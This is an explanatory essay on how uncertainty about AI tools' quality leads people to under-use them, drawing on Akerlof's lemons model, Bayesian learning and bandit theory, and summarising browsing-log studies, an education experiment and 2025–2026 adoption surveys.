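# How information asymmetry about AI capabilities leads consumers to under-adopt beneficial technologies

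## Why people may pass up a useful product they cannot judge

Suppose a bookkeeper spends two hours every Friday matching invoices to payments. An AI chatbot could do part of the job, but she has read that chatbots make up figures, so she expects little of them and has never used one. If a chatbot would in fact save her an hour a week, even after she checked its work, she loses that hour every week and never finds out because she doesn't try it.

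The basic claim is that people often cannot tell how good an AI system is before they use it. Some expect too little to try it, so they don't find out that it is better than they thought. Economists worked out most of this reasoning in the 1970s while studying used-car sales and shopkeepers unsure what price to charge.

Under-adoption means using a technology too little, or not at all, when using it more would leave the person better off, even after counting the price, the time it takes to learn it and check its output, and anything else they mind giving up, such as privacy. Over-adoption means using a technology when the person would do better without it. The same ignorance can lead to either error. For example, a colleague of the bookkeeper who trusts a chatbot on tax rules it gets wrong knows no more about what the chatbot can do than she does.

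### When the seller knows more than the buyer

Under information asymmetry, the seller knows more about the product's quality than the buyer does. *The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the classic account, and the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2001) ranked it as probably the most important single contribution to the economics of information. Someone who has driven a car for a year has a good idea whether it is sound, but a buyer seeing it for the first time does not, so good and bad cars sell for the same price. That price is too low for owners of good cars, who keep them. The cars left on sale are then worse on average, so buyers offer less. "Lemon" is American slang for a bad car, and economists now use the word for any low-quality product that buyers cannot tell from a good one.

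Akerlof built a numerical example in which the whole market disappears. Quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. An owner values a car at its quality, and a buyer values it at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to be sold. But at a price of 1, only owners who value their cars at 1 or less will sell. Those cars have an average quality of 0.5, which is worth 0.75 to a buyer, so nobody will pay 1. If the price falls to 0.75, owners of the better cars among these withdraw too, and the average quality falls to 0.375, which is worth about 0.56 to a buyer. No one trades at any price, because the cars on offer are worth at most three quarters of the price to buyers.

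The buyers in this example judge the cars on offer correctly, on average, and they are right to stay away. A campaign to raise their hopes would only get them cheated. They do underrate any good car that is offered for sale, but they can't tell which one it is. Akerlof also concluded that the harm from dishonesty includes the honest business it prevents, as well as the money that cheated customers lose. A firm that oversells a poor AI product may likewise drive customers away from a better firm.

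Akerlof's used-car market is an imperfect analogy for AI. The owner of a good car has a reason to withdraw it from sale, because he can keep driving it, but a software company gains nothing from an unsold subscription. If bad AI products drive out good ones, they more likely do so by discouraging investment. When buyers pay only for average quality, a firm that spends heavily on a more reliable system cannot recover the money because, as Akerlof noted of such markets generally, the reward for good quality goes mostly to sellers as a group.

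The remedies Akerlof lists either reveal quality or hold the seller responsible for it. A guarantee moves the risk to the seller. A brand name lets a disappointed customer retaliate by buying nothing else under that name. Chains work similarly. A traveller on an unfamiliar highway stops at a restaurant with a familiar sign, while a local resident can usually find somewhere better. Licences and diplomas certify skills. Disclosing test results is a similar remedy, but it can work only if the seller has results to disclose.

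### When neither side knows

Often the uncertainty is shared, because neither the seller nor the buyer knows how well the product will work for the buyer's task. A developer can measure how often a chatbot errs over thousands of test questions and still be unable to predict how it will handle one bookkeeper's invoices, with their odd abbreviations and missing dates.

The economist Phillip Nelson, in *Information and Consumer Behavior* (1970), distinguished search goods, whose quality a shopper can establish before paying, from experience goods, whose quality the buyer learns only by using them. Chatbots are largely experience goods, but for some tasks even using them may not reveal their quality. For example, a person who gets a fluent but wrong answer to a medical question may not discover the error.

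Akerlof's car example shows why the two problems need separating. He reworked it assuming that owners and buyers are equally informed. If neither can tell one car from another, owners will sell any car for 1, the average quality, and buyers will pay up to 1.5. Trade resumes, and the shared ignorance does no damage, because all the cars are sold for a gain of half a unit each, provided the buyers have enough money.

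That result depends on the average car being worth buying. When the average product is worth less than nothing to the buyer, shared ignorance is enough to stop all use, even by people the product would have suited. Buyers cannot learn from a label or guarantee of general quality how the product will perform on their own work. They have to try it, so the useful remedies are those that make trying it cheap, such as a free trial or a low introductory price.

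For most AI products, the developer knows things about the product's general reliability that customers do not, and nobody knows how well it will suit a given task.

### Prior beliefs and signals

How much one use of a product should change a person's mind depends on her prior belief, which is what she expects of the product before any experience of it, together with how sure she is. A signal is a piece of evidence about quality, such as one use, a news story or a label, and it may mislead by chance. Bayes' rule gives the right way to combine the two. The new odds that the product is good equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood of the signal if the product is good, divided by its likelihood if the product is bad.

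Suppose the bookkeeper thinks there is a 25% chance that a certain AI tool is good for her work. A good tool gives a useful answer 80% of the time and a bad one 40% of the time. Out of 100 such tools, 25 would be good and 75 bad. If each were tried once, 20 of the good tools and 30 of the bad ones would give a useful answer. So if her first answer is useful, the chance that her tool is good rises to 20 in 50, or 40%. The other 50 tools would give a useless answer, and only 5 of those are good, so a useless first answer lowers the chance to 10%.

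Neither a good first answer nor a bad one proves whether the tool is good, since even a good tool fails one first-time user in five. Someone who knew the tool well and began 95% confident that it was good would fall only to about 86% after the same bad answer. Two people can therefore see the same failure, reason equally well, and make different decisions about whether to keep using the tool.

### What a first try is worth

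In this example, a good tool saves the bookkeeper an average of 10 minutes per use, and a bad one wastes an average of 5. (These averages would result if a useful answer saved 17.5 minutes and a useless one wasted 20.) At a 25% chance that the tool is good, the expected value of one use is 0.25 × 10 − 0.75 × 5, or −1.25 minutes. A short-sighted user, who considers only the task in front of her, would refuse to use it. She would start using the tool only if she thought the chance that it was good was above one third.

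But she also learns from the first use. Suppose that a single trial reveals for certain whether the tool is good, and that she has 20 more tasks to do. If the tool is bad, she drops it. There is a one in four chance that it is good, in which case she gains 10 minutes on each of the 20 tasks, or 200 minutes. The later uses therefore gain her 0.25 × 200 = 50 minutes on average, or 48.75 after subtracting the average loss of 1.25 minutes on the trial. The trial would be worthwhile even if she had only one later task.

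Real trials reveal less. With the 80% and 40% rates from before, half of all trials end in a useful answer, which raises her estimate to 40%. Each further use is then worth 1 minute on average, so 20 more uses are worth 20 minutes. If the answer is useless, she quits. The plan is now worth 0.5 × 20 − 1.25 = 8.75 minutes. This slightly understates the value of trying, since she could still quit later if the results were poor.

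If the trial is even noisier, so that a good tool gives a useful answer 60% of the time and a bad one 50%, a useful answer raises her estimate only to 29%, short of the one third she needs. She would stop whatever the result, so she loses 1.25 minutes on a single trial that cannot change her decision. She would need three useful answers in a row before the tool looked worth using.

| Chance of a useful answer (good tool / bad tool) | Estimate that the tool is good, after one useful answer | Value of one trial with 20 tasks to follow |
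|---|---|---|
| 100% / 0% | 100% | +48.75 minutes |
| 80% / 40% | 40% | +8.75 minutes |
| 60% / 50% | 29% | −1.25 minutes |

The prior belief, the tool and the number of tasks are the same in every row, so whether the bookkeeper should try the tool depends on how much she can learn from one try. A free trial is therefore of little use to people who cannot tell a good result from a bad one.

### Why a careful learner can still stop too early

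Rothschild (1974), in *A two-armed bandit theory of market pricing*, asked whether a shopkeeper who takes the value of information fully into account must eventually learn how many customers will pay a given price. A two-armed bandit is a choice between two slot machines (once called "one-armed bandits") with unknown odds. Each pull wins or loses money and also teaches the gambler something about that machine. Bergemann and Välimäki, in *Bandit Problems*, a survey of the idea's uses in economics, describe a tension between exploration (trying every option to find the best) and exploitation (playing the one that now looks best).

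*Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies* (Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi, 2010) recounts Rothschild's finding that a seller who chooses among a limited set of prices may never learn the true state of demand, even when following the best possible policy. Each experiment costs money, and at some point another is no longer worth the cost, even though the seller could still be wrong about demand.

*Experimentation in a Duopoly* (Fishman and Gandal, 1992) illustrates the mechanism with a two-period example in which a monopolist does not know whether customers will pay 10 or only 6. Customers accept 6 in either case, so only charging 10 reveals what they will pay. Experimenting with the higher price is worthwhile only if the chance that customers will pay 10 exceeds 6/14, about 43%. A seller who puts that chance at 40% charges 6 twice and earns 12, because the experiment has an expected return of 11.6.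 If customers would have paid 10, the seller could have earned 20 but will never find out. Fishman and Gandal call this the persistence of error, a term they credit to Rothschild.

The bookkeeper is in a similar position. Doing the invoices by hand is her safe option, but it gives her no evidence about the chatbot. If each useless answer divides her odds that the tool is good by three, as in the 80%/40% case, three useless answers lower the probability she gives it from 25% to about 1.2%. Using it again would then lose her 4.8 minutes on average. Even if one more use were certain to reveal the tool's true quality, it would be worthwhile only if she had at least about 40 tasks left. With 20 left, she should quit for good. Among users of a good tool, 8 in 1,000 get three useless answers at the start. These eight reason correctly but end up without a tool that would have served them. They are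 in a belief trap, in which a person expects little from a product, stops using it, and so gets no evidence that could correct the expectation.

Low expectations of a useful tool tend to last longer than excessive optimism about a bad one, because people who expect little from a tool don't use it and so don't see evidence that would change their minds. Those who are too optimistic use the tool, see it fail, and correct their view. This asymmetry is the main theoretical reason to look for under-adoption in particular. It is weaker when users can't recognize the failures, such as a fluent but wrong answer to a medical question. In those cases, over-adoption can last just as long.

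People can also keep using a product without learning more about it. Harrison and colleagues studied a seller who knows that one of two demand patterns is true, but not which, and always charges the price that looks best for the next sale. In one of their examples, both patterns predict that half of customers will buy at a price of 1, so a seller who settles on that price learns nothing from further sales about which pattern is true. The equivalent for an AI tool is a task that good and bad systems do equally well. Someone who only asks a chatbot to correct spelling gets no evidence about whether it could reconcile accounts, and may under-use it for years even if they use it daily.

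Francetich and Kreps (2019), in *Choosing a Good Toolkit, II*, give reasons for caution about encouraging people to experiment more. They considered someone who repeatedly picks a set of tools and observes only how the chosen ones perform. If she cares only about her long-run average, she can try everything at ever wider intervals, pick what looks best the rest of the time, and be practically certain to learn the truth. But most people care more about the near future than the distant future, and for them there is always some chance that the best policy ends with an inferior option. In simulations that gave more weight to near-term results, methods known for eventually finding the truth could do badly because they explored too much early on.

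The result is weaker for consumers of AI, for two reasons. First, they can learn from other people. Fishman and Gandal report that the economist Lones Smith (1991) found that errors persist less when there are many learners whose payoffs do not depend on one another. The bookkeeper, for example, can ask a friend who has used the tool for invoices. Second, these models hold quality fixed, but AI systems change from one release to the next. An unfavourable verdict from two years ago is therefore weak evidence about today's product, and the case for trying it again occasionally is stronger than the arithmetic above implies.

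### Reasonable refusals and mistakes

Everyone who turned down a good tool lost something, but not all of them made a mistake. If only one tool in four is good, and a bookkeeper has a single task and no way to tell whether her tool is good, she is right to refuse it. Her decision is still right if the tool turns out to be good, because she could not have known that when she made it.

She makes a mistake if she has 20 similar tasks ahead and judges the tool by the first one alone, since she gives up an expected 8.75 minutes, or 48.75 if one trial would show her whether the tool works. She also makes a mistake if she keeps her estimate at 25% when easily available evidence would support 60%, or if she treats one bad answer as proof that the tool doesn't work. Better information helps correct an outdated estimate, but it doesn't help someone whose estimate is sound and who overlooks the value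 of learning from a trial. A subsidy for the first use could help that person. It could also help people who sensibly refused, by covering a risk that wasn't worth taking themselves.

Before anyone can blame low use on poor information, four things must hold:

1. The person would benefit from using the technology, after all costs.
2. The person expects less of it than the evidence warrants.
3. Correcting that belief would change what the person does.
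4. The added use would do the person good.

Evidence for one of these conditions is easy to mistake for evidence for another. A study may find that a chatbot saves its users time, but the people with most to gain tend to start first, so those who hold back may not save as much. A survey may find that non-users expect little of AI, and they may be right about their own work. The third condition can fail even when people's beliefs change. If the bookkeeper's estimate rises from 10% to 25%, she still has no reason to use the tool for any single task, because her estimate remains below one third. She may also object to sending clients' records to an outside company, and information about the tool's accuracy would not address that objection.

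The fourth condition differs from the first because a person who would gain from using AI on the right tasks may, once persuaded, use it on the wrong ones. Persuasion can also lead people to overestimate the tools. Suppose an advertisement raised everyone's estimate of the chance that a tool is good from 25% to 40%, while only one in four tools was still good. People with a single task would now use the tools and lose an average of 1.25 minutes each.

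## Which households use chatbots, and what the others lose

To show that someone under-uses chatbots, a researcher has to know what that person would gain from using them, but non-users leave no record of this. Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) tried to address this problem in *The Household Impact of Generative AI* by tracking what Americans did on their home computers before and after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

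### Who used ChatGPT at home

The records come from Comscore, which gives households free software and similar rewards for letting it log every website they visit. The records cover over 200,000 US households between 2021 and 2024, and the main analysis uses 42,886 of them. Blank and colleagues left out computers labelled as work machines and reweighted the sample to match the income and age of American internet users. They counted a household as a user once it had visited the ChatGPT website on the recorded computer, so this measure doesn't distinguish a single visit from daily use and leaves out use on phones.

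By the last quarter of 2024, 16.3% of households had used ChatGPT in this sense, up from 9.3% a year earlier. Some households may have used it only because they had more tasks it could help with, so the researchers measured each household's "exposure" from its browsing in 2021, before ChatGPT existed. An AI model listed the five main activities on each website and judged which of them ChatGPT could help with. A household's exposure is the share of its browsing time spent on sites, such as Wikipedia and the study site Quizlet, where the model judged that ChatGPT could help with at least four of the five. Facebook and Netflix scored zero.

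| Households | Exposure in 2021 | Had used ChatGPT, end of 2023 | Had used ChatGPT, end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low income | 10.0% | 7.1% | 13.3% |
| High income | 11.2% | 12.0% | 20.3% |
| Young | 11.7% | 14.1% | 24.1% |
| Old | 9.9% | 6.3% | 10.6% |

Blank and colleagues describe a widening "generative AI divide". In percentage points, the income gap did grow from 4.9 to 7.0, and the age gap from 7.8 to 13.5. But the relative income gap shrank, as high-income households went from 1.7 to 1.5 times as likely as low-income ones to have used ChatGPT. Young households stayed a little over twice as likely as old ones. The gap in points nearly always grows at first when a product spreads from almost nothing, so this growth is weak evidence that poorer households will stay behind.

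The exposure column is more informative because it hardly varies. Raising exposure by one standard deviation, a nearly fourfold increase, made a household 2.5 percentage points more likely to have used ChatGPT. At that rate, the difference in exposure between old and young households would explain about 0.3 points of the 13.5-point gap in their use. Either something other than a lack of suitable tasks kept older people away, or the measure is too crude to capture what they do online. Even in the most exposed third of households, only 20% had used ChatGPT by the end of 2024, compared with 12% in the least exposed third.

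### What the users gained

The researchers could not see what anyone typed into ChatGPT, so they looked at which other sites people visited in the same half-hour. About 80% of the time on those sites went to "productive" ones, a category that covers study, job search, shopping, health and paperwork. That was 25 percentage points more than among similar households that never used ChatGPT. Course platforms, writing aids and job boards were unusually common. But much of the difference was extra time on Google, which counts as productive whatever the person is searching for.

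Comparing users with non-users would not isolate ChatGPT's effect on browsing, because someone who loses a job, for example, may start using it for cover letters and also spend more time online. Blank and colleagues therefore used exposure as an instrument, meaning something that makes adoption more likely but is assumed to affect later browsing in no other way. Between 2022 and 2024, each standard deviation of exposure was associated with a 2.5-percentage-point increase in adoption, about 4% more leisure browsing and no clear change in productive browsing. If the whole 4% came from the extra 2.5% of households that adopted, their leisure browsing must have risen about 4.5-fold.

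That is a very large effect to infer from a small difference, and any other link between browsing in 2021 and leisure in 2024 would inflate it. Many of the most exposed sites are educational, so students who finished their courses in between could produce a similar pattern. The method is more credible because the browsing of more and less exposed households did not diverge in the year before ChatGPT's release, and most of the change came in 2024, when use rose sharply. But the result for productive sites is so imprecise that users' time there could have halved or doubled.

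Blank and colleagues inferred the time savings from a model of how households divide their time online, rather than observing them directly. When bad weather keeps people indoors, they browse more of everything, and productive browsing rises by about 0.68% for every 1% rise in leisure browsing. At that rate, a 4.5-fold rise in leisure browsing should have come with nearly a threefold rise in productive browsing, but productive browsing barely changed. Blank and colleagues attribute the shortfall to ChatGPT making productive tasks quicker, and estimate the efficiency gain at 76% to 176%. Under other assumptions in the same paper, the estimate is as low as 1%.

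These percentages are also easy to misread, because they are "scaled". If a tool makes a task more efficient, people may do more of the task instead of spending less time on it, and the scaled figure includes only the part of the gain that shows up as less time. If δ is the true gain in efficiency and η is the percentage by which people do more when efficiency rises by 1%, the scaled gain is (1 + δ)^(1 − η) − 1. In the paper's middle case η is about 0.84, so a scaled gain of 76% means that (1 + δ)^0.16 = 1.76 and the household is about 32 times as efficient. Undoing the scaling gives more than a twentyfold improvement in every case the paper considers, while the workplace studies that Blank and colleagues cite for comparison found improvements of 25% to 56%. A twentyfold average across all of a household's online chores is not believable, so the estimated jump in leisure is probably too big,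 or the model is wrong. The paper is decent evidence that households used ChatGPT mostly for chores and study, but it does not establish how many hours a non-user loses.

### An experiment with more and less educated adults

An experiment can measure gains more directly, because researchers assign the tool at random. For *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,174 adults in Argentina aged 25 to 45. Of the participants, 520 had at most a high-school diploma and less than half of a further degree, and the other 654 had more education. Everyone received an email from a fictional boss at a café, a delivery service or an appliance shop. They had to use a short report to diagnose what was going wrong, then reply with the diagnosis and a solution. The best replies earned about US$18. A randomly chosen group also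 had a chat assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4.1, with the report already loaded.

Without AI, more educated people scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than less educated people. (The unit is the spread of scores among less educated people working without AI.) The assistant raised less educated people's scores by 1.242 and more educated people's by 0.834, which cut the gap to 0.139. Less educated people with the assistant did much better than more educated people without it. When participants then answered questions about the same problem without the assistant, the less educated people who had used it did slightly better than those who had not, so there was no sign that they had stopped thinking.

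Cruces and colleagues probably understate how much AI helped with this task, since they suspect that 13% of the comparison group used it against the rules, and 16% of those offered the assistant ignored it. But they chose a task that AI does well and provided the assistant free, with a tutorial and the documents in place. A person at home has to find the tool, work out what to ask and decide whether to hand over the documents. The pattern also doesn't hold for every task. Cruces and colleagues mention an experiment by Otis and colleagues in which AI advice to Kenyan entrepreneurs had no average effect on profits and hurt the weaker businesses.

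Still, the less educated had more to gain on this task, and in the United States they use AI less. The *AI Adoption Report* (2026) from the survey organisation NORC puts personal use in November 2025 at 50% among adults with a high-school education or less and 78% among those with a bachelor's degree. This weakens one common reason for not worrying about non-users, which is that the people with most to gain start first. The experiment can't show whether less educated people lose more by using AI less, because that depends on how often they face tasks like the boss's email.

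### How many people use AI in 2026

Use has grown considerably since the browsing records end, but survey estimates of its level differ because they count different things. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence*, an ongoing survey of US employees, counts anyone who uses AI at work at least a few times a year. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked a yes-or-no question about whether people use generative AI, with ChatGPT as an example. Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in the Pew Research Center survey *Americans and AI 2026*, asked about chatbots, and NORC asked about "AI".

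| Source | Date | Who | What counts as use | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gallup | August 2026 | Employees | AI at work, a few times a year or more | 53% |
| Gallup | August 2026 | Employees | AI at work, a few times a week or more | 32% |
| Gallup | August 2026 | Employees | AI at work, daily | 16% |
| Bick and colleagues | May 2026 | Ages 18–64 | Generative AI, at work or elsewhere | 62% |
| Bick and colleagues | May 2026 | Workers aged 18–64 | Generative AI for their job | 45% |
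| Gottfried and colleagues | February 2026 | All adults | Any use of chatbots | About half |
| NORC | November 2025 | All adults | "AI" in everyday life, at least occasionally | 62% |

The 62% figure from Bick and colleagues leaves out people over 64. According to Gottfried and colleagues, about three quarters of that age group never use chatbots. In most of these figures, someone who tried a chatbot twice last spring also counts much the same as someone who depends on one.

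The age gap may have stopped growing. The detailed tables of Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) show the gap in ChatGPT use between adults under 30 and those 65 or over rising from 29 points in 2023 to 48 in 2025, then falling to 42 in 2026, when 61% of the younger group and 19% of the older group used it. Pew changed the wording of the question in 2026, which may explain part of the fall. NORC also reports a narrowing age gap, but its figures for personal use show the gap between under-30s and over-60s growing from 18 points to 23 during 2025.

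Most chatbot users think they benefit. Gottfried and colleagues found that 30% of all adults, or roughly three in five users, say chatbots help their productivity, while 5% say they hurt it. But people who found chatbots useless have mostly stopped using them, so their experience is missing from those answers.

### Why the others hold back

Price can't be the main reason employees don't use AI when their employer supplies it. Kemp, in *AI in the Workplace*, reports a Gallup survey of 23,717 US employees from February 2026. Those who had AI available at work but never used it could give several reasons: 46% preferred to keep working as they do now, 43% were worried about privacy or security, 43% had ethical objections and 39% did not believe AI could help with their work. At home, ChatGPT has had a free version since its release, and every household in the Comscore panel already had a computer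 and an internet connection. So neither the price of a basic chatbot nor a lack of equipment explains the gaps in that study, though price may well keep people from using the better, paid versions.

A lack of suitable tasks explains some non-use but leaves much of it unexplained. Bick and colleagues showed workers the ten most important tasks in their occupation and asked which they did, and which they did with AI. At most 70% of the workers who did any given task used AI for it. The task accounted for only 11% of the variation in use. The task and the individual worker together accounted for 44%, and age, sex, race and education explained little of the increase. Some of the increase may reflect differences within tasks, since two people who both prepare reports may be preparing very different ones. Clerical staff use AI much less than their tasks would suggest. Only 8% of receptionists use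 it, against a predicted 54%, and confidential records or employers' rules may be part of the reason.

Privacy worries don't seem to decide who starts using chatbots, since they are almost as common among Kemp's infrequent users (38%) as among non-users. Ethical objections do differ between the two groups, with 43% of non-users holding them against 25% of infrequent users. Someone who objects to AI on principle may know exactly how good it is, and by her own standards she is not under-adopting.

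In the Pew survey by Gottfried and colleagues, six in ten people who don't use chatbots said lack of interest was a major reason, while fewer than a third said not knowing how was a major reason. About seven in ten thought they were unlikely to start within a year. Lack of interest, the most common answer, is also the hardest to interpret, because someone who believes chatbots are useless will say she isn't interested whether or not she is right. NORC's figures on trust are similarly ambiguous. Some 80% of daily users have at least some trust in information from AI, compared with 20% of people who never use it. A belief trap would produce that pattern, but the same pattern would appear if everyone had correctly judged whether AI suited them.

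Some people refuse to use AI because of their own experience with it. Fortune (2026) interviewed a lawyer who had tried AI for legal research and found that it made things up, even in products built for lawyers. Telling her what AI can do would teach her little, unless the products have improved since she tried them.

The best evidence that many other non-users are missing something comes from people whose jobs led them to use AI. Bick and colleagues compared workers in the same broad occupation whose tasks made AI use more or less likely, judging by AI use among other people doing those tasks. Workers who took up AI because of their tasks became about 50 percentage points more likely to use it outside work, with a margin of error of about 25 points either way. This estimate assumes that people who were already keen on AI hadn't chosen those tasks. If everyone who avoided AI at home had correctly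 judged it useless there, using it at work should have made no difference. But using it at work may have taught people how to write a good request, corrected a low opinion of AI or made it a habit, and the data can't separate these explanations. The data also don't show that people benefited from the extra use at home. To find out whether people were wrong to avoid chatbots, a researcher would have to record what they expected of a chatbot before they used it, and then measure how well it did on their own work.

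## A study of early ChatGPT users whose low expectations were never corrected

In *Learning to Adopt Generative AI*, Ma, Xu and colleagues (2024) used the sequence of people's choices between ChatGPT and a search engine to infer what those people expected from ChatGPT and how well it served them, because they had no direct data on either. Someone who uses ChatGPT more and more often has presumably found it better than she expected, and someone who drifts back to Google, worse. They also named the belief trap in this paper, which they revised in February 2026.

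### Six months of browsing records

Ma and colleagues, like Blank and colleagues, used browsing logs that a data company had paid Americans to share. The logs run from ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022 to the end of May 2023 and cover 11,752 people who were active on at least 60 days. Of these, 1,386 used ChatGPT at least once. The analysis covers the 1,344 who used it at least twice, because people who used it only once made no later choice to compare with the first. Each person's data starts on the day they first used ChatGPT or clicked on a news article about it, which gives 134,022 user-days in total, or about 100 per person.

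In these early records, people made an average of 15.3 visits a day to Google or Bing and 1.2 to ChatGPT, so ChatGPT got about 7% of these visits. On at least half of the user-days, the person did not open ChatGPT. Each new chat counts as a separate visit, so three chats in one evening count as three visits.

### How the model works

Each time a person wants something from the internet, she picks either ChatGPT or a search engine. Let v be ChatGPT's true average usefulness to her and c the search engine's. These quantities, which economists call utilities, have no natural unit, and only the difference between them affects her choice. She knows c from years of using search engines, but she has to guess v. Her belief about v has a best guess, m, and a variance, σ², which measures how unsure she is. Ma and colleagues gave everyone a starting guess of 0 and a starting variance of e⁴, or about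 55.

Every use of ChatGPT gives her a signal. Signals equal v on average, but they vary from one use to the next with variance τ². After n uses with signals s₁ to sₙ, Bayes' rule gives her a new belief:

new guess = (m/σ² + (s₁ + … + sₙ)/τ²) ÷ (1/σ² + n/τ²)

new variance = 1 ÷ (1/σ² + n/τ²)

Her new guess is a weighted average of her old guess and her experience, with a weight of n ÷ (n + τ²/σ²) on experience. If her signals are noisy (τ² is large), each use changes her guess only slightly, so she learns slowly. News articles about ChatGPT enter the formulas in the same way as uses, but with their own variance.

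Her guess then determines how often she picks ChatGPT, through what economists call a logit rule:

chance of picking ChatGPT = e^m ÷ (e^m + e^c)

The rule gives a probability because some questions suit a chatbot and others suit a search engine, for reasons the researchers can't see. If a user thinks the two are equally useful, she picks each half the time. If she thinks ChatGPT is better by one unit, she picks it 73% of the time.

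Ma and colleagues let v and τ² depend on a person's education, age, sex and race, the share of her earlier searches in English, and how far language models can do the tasks in her occupation. They also divided people into two "latent classes" that differ in how useful they find the two tools and how noisy their experiences are, but that no recorded trait identifies. They then chose the values that made the recorded choices most likely. Roughly, how a person expects ChatGPT to compare with search can be inferred from her first choices, v from the rate of use she settles at, and τ² from the time she takes to settle.

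### One user, worked through

Every trait in the formulas is zero for a woman under 35 who is not white, did not go to college, made none of her earlier searches in English, and has a job with no tasks that a language model could do. Only the constants remain. If she is in the second latent class, which contains about 21% of users, ChatGPT's true utility to her is 2.11 and the search engine's is 1.03.

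Since her first guess is 0, she starts by choosing ChatGPT 1 ÷ (1 + e^1.03), or about 26%, of the time. If she knew its true utility, she would choose it about 75% of the time. Her signals have a variance of about 6,600, which is 121 times her starting variance, so n uses get a weight of n ÷ (n + 121) in her belief. One use gets about 0.8% of the weight, 121 uses get half, and 300 uses get 71%.

Even a weight of 0.8% matters because the signals are so noisy. Their standard deviation is 81, on a scale where ChatGPT's true advantage over search is about 1. If her first use is one standard deviation worse than average, her guess falls to −0.65, and she picks ChatGPT 16% of the time instead of 26%.

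The table compares two women with these characteristics. So far, the unlucky one's experiences have been one standard deviation worse than average, and the lucky one's have been one standard deviation better. About one woman in six would have worse experiences than the unlucky one.

| Uses so far | Weight of her experience | Chance she picks ChatGPT next, if unlucky | Chance she picks ChatGPT next, if lucky |
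|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 26% | 26% |
| 1 | 0.8% | 16% | 41% |
| 10 | 8% | 6% | 75% |
| 100 | 45% | 2% | 97% |
| 300 | 71% | 5% | 98% |

Good and bad luck are equally common, but the effects of bad luck last longer. After ten uses, the lucky woman picks ChatGPT 13 times as often as the unlucky one, so she would soon correct an opinion that was too high. The unlucky woman picks it about once in 18 tries. At that rate, she would need about 1,800 visits to either tool to use ChatGPT another 100 times. That would take more than a year and a half at three visits a day, the median in the data.

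The same woman would learn much faster in the first latent class, where three uses are enough for experience to outweigh her starting guess. One unlucky first use would still reduce how often she picks ChatGPT from 35% of the time to about 2%. But she would need little evidence to recover, since ten more uses would cut the weight of that first use from 26% to 7%.

### Who gained most and who learned slowest

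The next table gives the main estimates as multiples. The middle column shows how each trait changes the odds that a person picks ChatGPT once she knows how useful it is to her. The last column shows how the trait changes the variance of her signals, so a figure above 1 means slower learning.

| Trait | Odds of picking ChatGPT, once fully informed | Variance of signals |
|---|---|---|
| Male | × 4.1 | × 0.82 |
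| Aged 35–47, compared with under 35 | × 0.41 | × 1.19 |
| Over 47, compared with under 35 | × 0.31 | × 1.33 |
| White | × 0.41 | × 0.49 |
| Some college education | × 0.58 | × 0.76 |

Men, younger people and people in occupations where language models can do more of the work gained more from each use and learned faster. People without a college education, non-white people and those who searched less in English also gained more from each use but learned more slowly. If the estimates are right, these last three groups lost the most from low expectations.

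Ma and colleagues suggest that people without a college education get less out of search engines than people with one, but find ChatGPT's plain answers just as easy to use. If so, they would gain more by switching from search engines to ChatGPT.

These "gains" come entirely from how often people end up choosing ChatGPT, so a student who copies wrong answers and never notices would count as gaining a great deal. The model assumes that people's experiences are right on average, so it can't reveal over-adoption by people who keep overrating ChatGPT because they can't spot its errors.

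The learning results are also ambiguous. Ma and colleagues attribute the differences largely to "AI literacy", meaning skill in using and judging AI, but they acknowledge that signals can be noisy because ChatGPT's usefulness varies from one use to the next. If ChatGPT was more erratic in languages other than English, even users who judged its answers perfectly would have learned slowly, and the remedy would be a more reliable product.

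Signals are 42 times as variable in the second latent class as in the first, while no trait in the table changes the variance by much more than a factor of two. The researchers therefore did not record most of what makes someone a slow learner.

### How often people got trapped, and what freed them

A user in a belief trap underestimates ChatGPT and so rarely uses it. In Ma and colleagues' model, no user stops completely, because the logit rule always leaves some chance of choosing ChatGPT. Counting trapped users therefore requires choosing a date. In an earlier version of the paper, Ma and colleagues counted them after one year, purely for illustration.

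The trap rates come from simulations. Ma and colleagues did not identify any actual person in the data as trapped. They simulated 10,000 belief paths for each of two representative users, a fast learner and a slow one. (The slow learner is between 35 and 47, so she is not the woman in the example above.) The slow learner got trapped far more often, though the paper shows the rates only as bars in a chart, without percentages. Her trap rate stayed far higher even when the researchers gave her the fast learner's true utility, so the difference wasn't because ChatGPT was less useful to her.

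They then simulated three remedies. The first was training, which in the simulation means only that the slow learner must first use ChatGPT a set number of times, whatever she thinks of it. After about 200 to 400 uses, her trap rate was close to the fast learner's. Ma and colleagues estimate that this would take less than 25 days of ordinary information-seeking, but they assume the average of about 16 visits a day, all of them to ChatGPT. At the median of three a day, it would take two to four months. The earlier version of the paper estimated 100 to 150 uses, so the number depends on details of the model.

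Matching fast learners is a modest goal, since they get trapped too. By the published estimates, about 44% of women like the one in the example would still rate ChatGPT below a search engine after 300 compulsory uses. The simulation also doesn't count the time these uses take, which would be ten hours at two minutes each. Real training programmes teach people what to ask and how to check the answers, which the simulation leaves out.

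The second remedy was reading news about AI. Ma and colleagues found that slow learners would need to read about AI at the average rate for two to four years to get close to the fast learner's trap rate, and concluded that training was more practical. But the average person in the sample clicked on only about 0.01 articles about ChatGPT a day, so two to four years of reading is roughly 7 to 15 articles. If the model is right, a dozen articles help a slow learner as much as a few hundred uses of ChatGPT, and giving her those articles in a single week would be much cheaper than training.

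That is hard to believe, because it follows from the assumption that every article is, on average, an accurate signal of how useful ChatGPT would be to that reader. A journalist knows nothing about the reader's tasks, and news coverage can lean towards hype or alarm for months at a time. The simulation shows that people read little about ChatGPT, but it is poor evidence of how much they would learn if they read more.

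The third remedy was a better product. The slow learner's trap rate fell to the fast learner's only when an upgrade raised her utility by 300% to 1,000%, or made her learn 10 to 50 times faster. The utility percentages are hard to interpret because zero on this scale is the starting belief. With a 300% rise, the woman in the example would, if fully informed, pick ChatGPT over a search engine 99.9% of the time. Even so, the result makes sense, because someone who doesn't use the product never sees that it has improved.

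### Testing the estimates

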